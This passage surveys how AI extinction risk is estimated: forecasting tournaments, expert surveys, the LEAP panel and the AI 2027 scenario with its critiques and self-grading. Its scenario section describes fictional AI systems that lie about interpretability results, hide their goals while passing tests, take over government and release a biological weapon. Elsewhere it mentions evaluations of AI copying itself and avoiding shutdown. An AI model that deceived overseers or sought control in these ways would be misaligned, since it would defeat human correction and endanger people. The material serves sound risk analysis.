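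The main objection is that a number looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, and Jackson and colleagues write that more detail may create "a false sense of accuracy". A company could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until its product's estimated risk fell below the legal limit, and an auditor without better data might be unable to prove the estimate wrong.

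SaferAI staff helped to write all four of the papers discussed in this section, so much of the case for requiring risk models comes from people who build them. They have been open about the models' weaknesses, which matter more for some uses than others. A rough model can show that two experts disagree about a single stage, or that one safeguard matters more than another, even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten. But certifying that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper limit on the risk, and a model that covers only some of the scenarios provides something closer to a lower limit.

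All five fields, including aviation and nuclear power, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst failures. Engineers can give these guarantees because they understand how their machines work. AI developers cannot yet give comparable ones, so a regulator who copied only the probability calculations would rely on them more heavily than nuclear regulators do, with much less data to support them.

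## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Forecasting tournaments and surveys ask people directly how likely an AI catastrophe is by a given date, without first diagramming how it could happen. Analysts who do draw such diagrams usually ask experts for the numbers too. Organisers of tournaments and surveys can put the same question to hundreds of people, compare groups and ask again a few years later. They have found large disagreements, which persisted even when they paid people on opposing sides to argue for months.

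### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate change or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts about pathogens, describes how participants first worked alone and then in groups. There were four stages:

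1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the two sides debated.
4. Each merged team read another team's written arguments before its members made their final forecasts.

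The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments, so participants had a reason to share their best evidence.

Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead author, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team asked separately about extinction and catastrophe. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end, while extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Extinction could therefore include cases with a few thousand survivors, who Vermeer thinks could revive the species. Neither definition covers disempowerment, so a forecaster who expected AI to take permanent control but leave everyone alive should have answered 0% to both questions about AI.

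The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with the rows on AI giving the answers of the AI experts only:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

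The AI experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Most of that difference comes from the chance of a catastrophe happening at all, which the experts put nearly six times as high. If AI did kill a tenth of humanity, the experts' medians imply a 25% chance that it would go on to kill nearly everyone, and the superforecasters' medians imply 18%. (Dividing medians is only a rough guide, for the same reason that multiplying them is.)

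Four months of discussion barely changed these views. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce a consensus. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls the lack of agreement puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, since people who do that should converge as they share what they know. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

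To support that explanation, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be. But the pattern in their forecasts could also be reasonable, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems much more capable than those of 2022 should give low forecasts for 2030 and high ones for 2100.

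The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people made their forecasts before most of them had used a capable language model.

### Scoring forecasts for 2100

A forecasting tournament usually compares forecasts with what happened and rewards whoever came closest. Organisers can't score forecasts about 2100 this way soon enough to reward the forecasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed asking forecasters to predict one another's judgements instead, a method called reciprocal scoring.

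In the XPT, participants gave their own probability for each long-run question and predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers scored the predicted medians. A participant who put the chance of extinction by AI at 10%, but expected the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%, could report both numbers honestly and would score well if the second was close to the actual median.

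Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful, well-informed people will conclude, which is meant to give them a reason to study the question carefully too. Some evidence suggests that people who score well this way also forecast near events accurately, but it is unknown whether that holds for events decades away. If the group shares a mistake, a forecaster who predicts the mistake gets a high score, while one who relies on better evidence that the others haven't seen gets a low one. A forecaster can therefore earn a good reciprocal score on extinction by understanding the other participants, even if those participants are wrong about the risk.

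### What happened to the short-run forecasts

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute compared the tournament's forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

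Parity overall concealed a large miss on AI. The questions covered three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. A fourth question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the results that occurred, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

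| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately because they had better judgement about AI in particular, or they may have expected technology in general to move quickly and been lucky in one field. The first explanation would give anyone who thinks that faster AI progress means more danger a reason to trust the experts on extinction as well. But the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts' forecasts for the capture of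 carbon dioxide from the air were 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' were 32 times too high.

The Institute then tested whether the people who had been most accurate in the short run were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer the 3% estimate to the 0.38% estimate, or the reverse.

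Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule is useful for forecasting extinction. The no-change rule, for example, would give it a probability of zero every year. The median of many people's forecasts did much better than a single forecaster and at least as well as the no-change rule, but not clearly better than extending the trend.

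More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### A debate designed to find the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, after ChatGPT had become well known and OpenAI had released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical, to work out why they disagreed. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the worried group as domain experts, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

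They forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which people were rich but disempowered would again not count.

After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap remained almost as wide as it was at the start. It was also much wider than in the XPT, as expected, since the organisers chose people for their disagreement.

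The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their forecasts for 2100. A good crux should be expected to bring forecasters' estimates closer together, not just raise them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She thinks a dangerous ability has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 25% if it appeared and lower it to 15% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives the ability a 10% chance of appearing. He would move to 0.55% if it appeared and 0.05% if it didn't. An observer who takes the midpoint, a 30% chance that the ability appears, would expect the worried forecaster to end at 18% on average and the sceptic at 0.2%. The expected gap between them would therefore shrink from 19.9 percentage points to 17.8.

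The expected gap shrinks only because the two disagree about how likely the ability is by 2030. If they had given it the same chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 19.9 points, however much either answer might have moved them. The same would be true of any other near-term event whose likelihood they agreed on.

One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated in its full report that learning the answer would close the gap of 20 percentage points by about one point. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the near future. They differed more about the longer term and about how strong the evidence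 must be before anyone takes an unprecedented disaster seriously.

The two groups' views were much closer over a longer period. Asked about the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. This question also covered a wider range of outcomes, so the longer period may not explain all of the agreement. Still, the result suggests that many sceptics have more doubts about when AI might cause a catastrophe than about whether it could.

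With 11 people on each side, the medians are weak evidence about experts or superforecasters in general. The more useful finding, reported in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025, *Risk Analysis*), is that the two sides failed to converge. This repeats the XPT's result with people who had agreed to concentrate on this one disagreement. Carlsmith, too, had changed his views only a little after reading the superforecasters' answers on his premises.

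### A panel that answers every month

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including people from industry and academia. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the expert panel's median probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe, depending on how fast it advances before 2030. The panel considered the question between 19 May and 10 June 2026, using the XPT's definition of a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental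 and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

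These figures are conditional, so an overall estimate also requires a probability for each scenario. Someone who thought only these two scenarios possible, and gave the rapid one a 25% chance, would arrive at 4% by 2100. That is a third of what the XPT's AI experts gave for the same event in 2022. Even for the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' estimate is only 10%. The XPT recruited many people who work on existential risks, while LEAP draws on a wider range of people who study, build or regulate AI, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

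In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to about 30%. Panellists who gave AI a high share argued that it will soon play a part in every other danger, and therefore in almost every catastrophe. If they are right, forecasts for war or pandemics already include some of the risk from AI, and adding them to a forecast for AI would count that risk twice.

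The panel also forecast smaller disasters. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% from the superforecasters and 35% from the public. So superforecasters are not always less worried than experts. They may be more skeptical that a disaster would become an existential catastrophe than that AI will cause serious accidents.

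The wording of such forecasting questions affects how they are resolved as well as how people answer them. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

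The Institute had a similar problem with its own results from LEAP's first round. Panellists read three descriptions of AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as closest to the truth. The Institute initially presented these answers as the probability of each scenario, but reworded this after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* criticised it. The predicted share can differ from the probability. For example, a panellist who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 20% for that scenario while giving it no chance of happening.

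The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for AGI among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists' forecasts can also vary widely around the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from 2025, when panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

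### The AI Impacts surveys

LEAP's organisers choose their experts, whereas the research group AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences to take its survey. It has done this four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that most questions stay the same, so changes can be tracked over time.

Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

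In 2024 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5% on the same question in 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them change their minds. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. It is well above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Across the three versions of the question in 2024, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

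This 10% and the XPT's 3% for AI experts are estimates for different events. The AI Impacts survey counted disempowerment as well as extinction and set no date, while the XPT counted only extinction by 2100.

AI Impacts also asks about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which researchers think it has a 50% chance of existing moved as follows:

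| Survey | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 reflect changed opinions or different respondents. The largest change came in 2023, when AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two venues to six, so the 2022 and 2023 results are not entirely comparable.

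### How much the wording changes the answer

The best evidence on how wording affects answers comes from the 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research). AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the general version quoted above, 5% for the same question limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version that asked only about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

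Respondents gave higher estimates for the narrower question, about loss of control, than for the broader one. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment. But different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The narrower question probably got higher estimates because naming a particular route made it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

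Answers to questions about timing can differ far more. In 2024, researchers who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they would seem able to do every job as well. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

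Existential risk seems less prominent when surveys ask about concern instead of probability. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. These results are compatible with the 10% median, because someone can think that a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about problems that already exist.

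*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a large Delphi study, produced much higher risk estimates than LEAP. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see one another's views in between. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk. For 18 of them, they gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The median forecasts of LEAP's experts imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with 50 deaths or the same financial loss, even though that threshold is easier to meet.

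The risks in the Delphi study surely overlap, which would bring the total well below 85%, but not below the 10% for a single risk. Dividing a danger into many parts and asking about each one also tends to raise people's estimates, much as Soares would expect from a list of ways things could go wrong. Neither figure directly measures the risk of extinction, because a very expensive accident could meet both definitions without killing anyone.

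### Who answers

About one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Among those who answered the extinction questions, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could range from about 5%, if all those who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 95%, if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is realistic, but we can't tell from the reply rate alone where the share falls between them.

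People who worry about AI may be keener to answer a survey about its future. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of the opposite bias, since researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be overrepresented. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. AI Impacts replies to critics in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is because they misunderstand it.

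Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard University put the risk at around 50% before it began, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' question, adding a note about "unimpeded" development, and asked it more than two years later. These differences may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably reflects who goes to such an event.

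Expertise can bias a sample too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. The survey data can't show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for whose estimate deserves more weight.

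Some critics object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects concern about AI extinction with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It also reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms AI already causes. This complaint is about priorities, so it would apply even if every figure in the survey were accurate.

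Researchers' views on policy may also have changed since the latest AI Impacts survey. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said a slower pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% said a faster pace would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Events in the two years between the surveys could explain the difference, but so could a different sample or the new survey's option of stopping altogether.

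*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 language models from 33 developers to the extinction question. This adds almost nothing to the human evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many discussions of these same surveys. The models' training data also overlap so much that their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

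Most of these surveys require a number, so they either lose people who don't think they can give one or record figures that those people don't believe. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it between 60% and 80%, and others called it low. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a third group said that far too little is known to make any estimate.

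## Written scenarios of how events could unfold

Two forecasters can give the same probability of catastrophe while imagining quite different events. Written scenarios describe those events, including who does what, in which month, and why nobody stops it. Some scenarios follow a single detailed path and forecast roughly how their writers expect things to go. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of these. Other writers describe several contrasting futures for planners, usually without saying which is most likely. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote its five futures for this purpose.

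A forecast is wrong to the extent that events differ from it, but a set of planning scenarios can be useful even if none of them happens, as long as it shows officials that a policy they were relying on would fail in some of them.

### Why detail makes a story easier to check and less likely

The probabilities of a scenario's claims multiply, as those of Carlsmith's premises do. If a scenario makes ten claims and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11%. But detail also makes a forecast testable. A forecast that the leading company will earn $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 could prove false, whereas almost nothing could refute the claim that AI will soon transform business.

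In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. For example, they made themselves specify their fictional AI's goal, although Lifland recalls giving that goal a probability of only 10% or 20%. The whole story can't be more probable than this one detail, so by that estimate its probability is at most 20%. A reader can reject the detail and still accept the danger, since an AI with a different goal might also try to take over.

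A scenario made up of the most likely event for each month would contain too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It would never appear in the scenario, because in any given month it probably won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably still contains too few surprises.

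### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project. Thomas Larsen joined them around mid-year. Romeo Dean forecast the supply of computing power and the security of AI companies, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, comments from hundreds of reviewers and independent forecasts by a company called FutureSearch. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 to anyone who writes a high-quality alternative scenario.

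The website presents the story alongside numerical forecasts, which shaped it to different degrees. Lifland told AXRP that the computing forecasts came early and went more or less directly into the scenario. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would then improve came later, and were mainly a way to explain the authors' reasoning. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

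The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the project began. By publication his median had moved somewhat later, and Lifland's was around 2031, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median. For example, someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later decades, has a median after 2029.

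### From automated research to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to build advanced AI. Its main steps, according to the AI Futures Project's summary and Lifland's account, are these:

1. In 2026, AI becomes much better at coding and speeds up OpenBrain's research. China is short of chips and concentrates its new ones in a single huge complex of data centres.
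2. In early 2027, OpenBrain automates coding. China steals its best model, which reduces the American lead to a few months and brings the US government further into the company's affairs.
3. AI systems take over AI research, and each generation helps to build a more capable one. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.
4. Humans understand less and less of what the systems are doing. The systems develop long-term goals of their own and try to ensure that their successors share those goals.
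5. OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has lied about the results of interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. They suspect that it lied because the research could expose it. A leak causes a public outcry.
6. A committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to carry on or slow down.

The third step leaves less time for everything that follows. In the scenario, an AI as good as the best human coders makes AI research four times as fast, a superhuman AI researcher makes it 25 times as fast, and superintelligence makes it 2,000 times as fast. At 25 times the old pace, a year's progress takes about two weeks. The committee therefore has little time to investigate. The evidence of misalignment is worrying but inconclusive, China is close behind, and the people voting would lose power if they slowed down.

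### Where the two endings part

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. The government deploys OpenBrain's AI throughout the armed forces and the administration, partly because it performs so well and partly because officials fear China. The United States and China later agree to run a shared AI meant to serve both countries. But both sides' systems are misaligned, so the agreement protects neither population. The AI oversees the construction of vast numbers of robots and, in 2030, releases a biological weapon.

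This order of events avoids several of the obstacles that RAND's researchers identified. The AI doesn't attack until robots can keep it running without people, which meets the last of RAND's four requirements. By then it also controls the government, a possibility the Existential Risk Observatory raised in its objection to the RAND study. But the story doesn't resolve the problem of scattered survivors that RAND raised. In the website's summary the weapon kills everyone, while Lifland says it kills most or almost all people. He thinks the choice of weapon matters little, because the outcome is overdetermined once everybody has deferred to misaligned systems.

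In the slowdown ending, the government merges the leading American AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to systems whose written reasoning people can read, catches misalignment as it appears and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. China's AI is still misaligned but weaker, and it accepts resources in distant space in return for its cooperation.

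Lifland says all the authors would agree that people in the slowdown ending had no good reason to be confident that things would turn out well. The team tried for some time to write a happy ending in which alignment took more than a few months to solve, but could not produce one that seemed realistic. This is better evidence of which political events the team found believable than of which are possible. The slowdown ending also leaves the committee with power over everyone else, and things go well because its members happen to use that power fairly benevolently. With different members, the result could be one of the permanent dictatorships in Martin's review.

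The team returned to the problem in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team says the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

### The models behind the dates

The original forecast has two parts: when AI will fully automate coding, and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

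The first part relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, and most of its tasks are in software. Lifland and his colleagues extended the trend in time horizons and estimated what horizon would be long enough for full automation.

The time the horizon takes to double stays constant under exponential growth and shrinks with each doubling under superexponential growth. The original model gave each of these a 45% probability and slower growth 10%. Lifland argues for superexponential growth on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon must at some point become infinite. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, whereas someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new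 ones for a 500-year project.

The choice of curve matters a great deal. In an invented example, an AI starts with a one-hour horizon that doubles in four months, and automation requires a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 84 months | 36 months |

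Under the superexponential curve, an AI whose starting time horizon is about a thousand times shorter arrives only about eight months later. The horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, however short it is at the start. The predicted date therefore depends mainly on how fast the doubling time shrinks, which is hard to measure from existing data. Lifland told AXRP that he set this rate mostly by intuition, with some weight on fitting past results.

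The second part of the forecast concerns a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and so produces better AI sooner. The loop is slowed because each further improvement in software is harder to find. The forecasters think that early automation of coding would suggest a fast path from there to superintelligence, because if coding needs relatively little computing power and few new ideas, the remaining steps probably do too.

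### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long criticism of the timelines model. It describes the model as a fairly simple program of about 300 lines and objects to many of its assumptions. A reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, says that much of the criticism concerns the superexponential curve and the lack of justification for it. Its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when experimenting with the code.

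Lifland checked a draft of the critique for errors. He had released an updated version of the model on 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique. titotal thought the update dealt with some of the objections but most still stood.

Lifland accepted that the model was imperfect but defended it as the least bad one available. He argued that publishing it showed where the team's dates came from and let people like titotal find its faults. titotal wanted a model to have a stronger theoretical basis, or to fit existing data well, before anyone based decisions on its predictions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the criticism but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with the past.

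Both positions are reasonable, because a flawed model can help people see exactly where they disagree but shouldn't make anyone more confident of a date. Lifland seems to have been similarly cautious about his own model. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. The AI Futures Project reports that he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

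The critique is about dates. Whether AI automates coding in 2027 or 2035, the later steps of the story may or may not follow.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario with what had happened by then. It expresses progress on each quantity as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that reality was moving half as fast. It estimates the overall pace at about 65%.

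| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors, who graded their own predictions, combine the measures. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the authors thought that this gave the subject too much weight. They instead averaged within categories first, which gave lower results, from 58% to 66%.

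One grade also depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model. It was growing at 66% of the pace in the graph the team first published, which contained an error.

The authors gave themselves a low mark for their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The results led the team to conclude that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one author says the mark is arguably too harsh, because there was significant progress during 2025 from this lower starting point.

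Most of the descriptive predictions did well. AI agents appeared that could order food or book travel, but few people used them, while specialised coding agents became valuable at work. The authors acknowledge that some of these predictions were easy to get right because they described things that were already true.

The AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, with 75% as its working figure. The increase doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up, because the team also removed some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out far too high.

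The later assessment also found clearer misses. In the story, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and given them priority for computing power. The authors think this hasn't happened, because they would have heard about it. They also expected OpenBrain to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but they judge that Anthropic and OpenAI are not. They say their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

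### What nobody can grade yet

The grades cover *AI 2027*'s predictions about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the early use of AI agents. Almost everything that makes the scenario a story about existential risk is still untested, because superintelligence, the committee's vote, the robots, the takeover and the extinction all come after the period graded so far.

Good grades on the first part are weak evidence for the second, because someone who expected the same benchmark scores and revenues but thought that AI would stay under human control would have received the same grades. The AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments might do many different things.

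Predictions about misalignment are especially hard to grade. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can confirm a claim that a model is aligned the way they can confirm a benchmark score. The dangerous systems in the scenario also hide their goals and pass their tests, so seeing no trouble in 2027 would fit both the scenario and a safer world. But if much better methods repeatedly failed to find hidden goals, that would count against the scenario.

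### How the authors' forecasts have moved

The team also updates its own forecasts, separately from the grades. It now uses the "Automated Coder" as its milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder, from three years to one.

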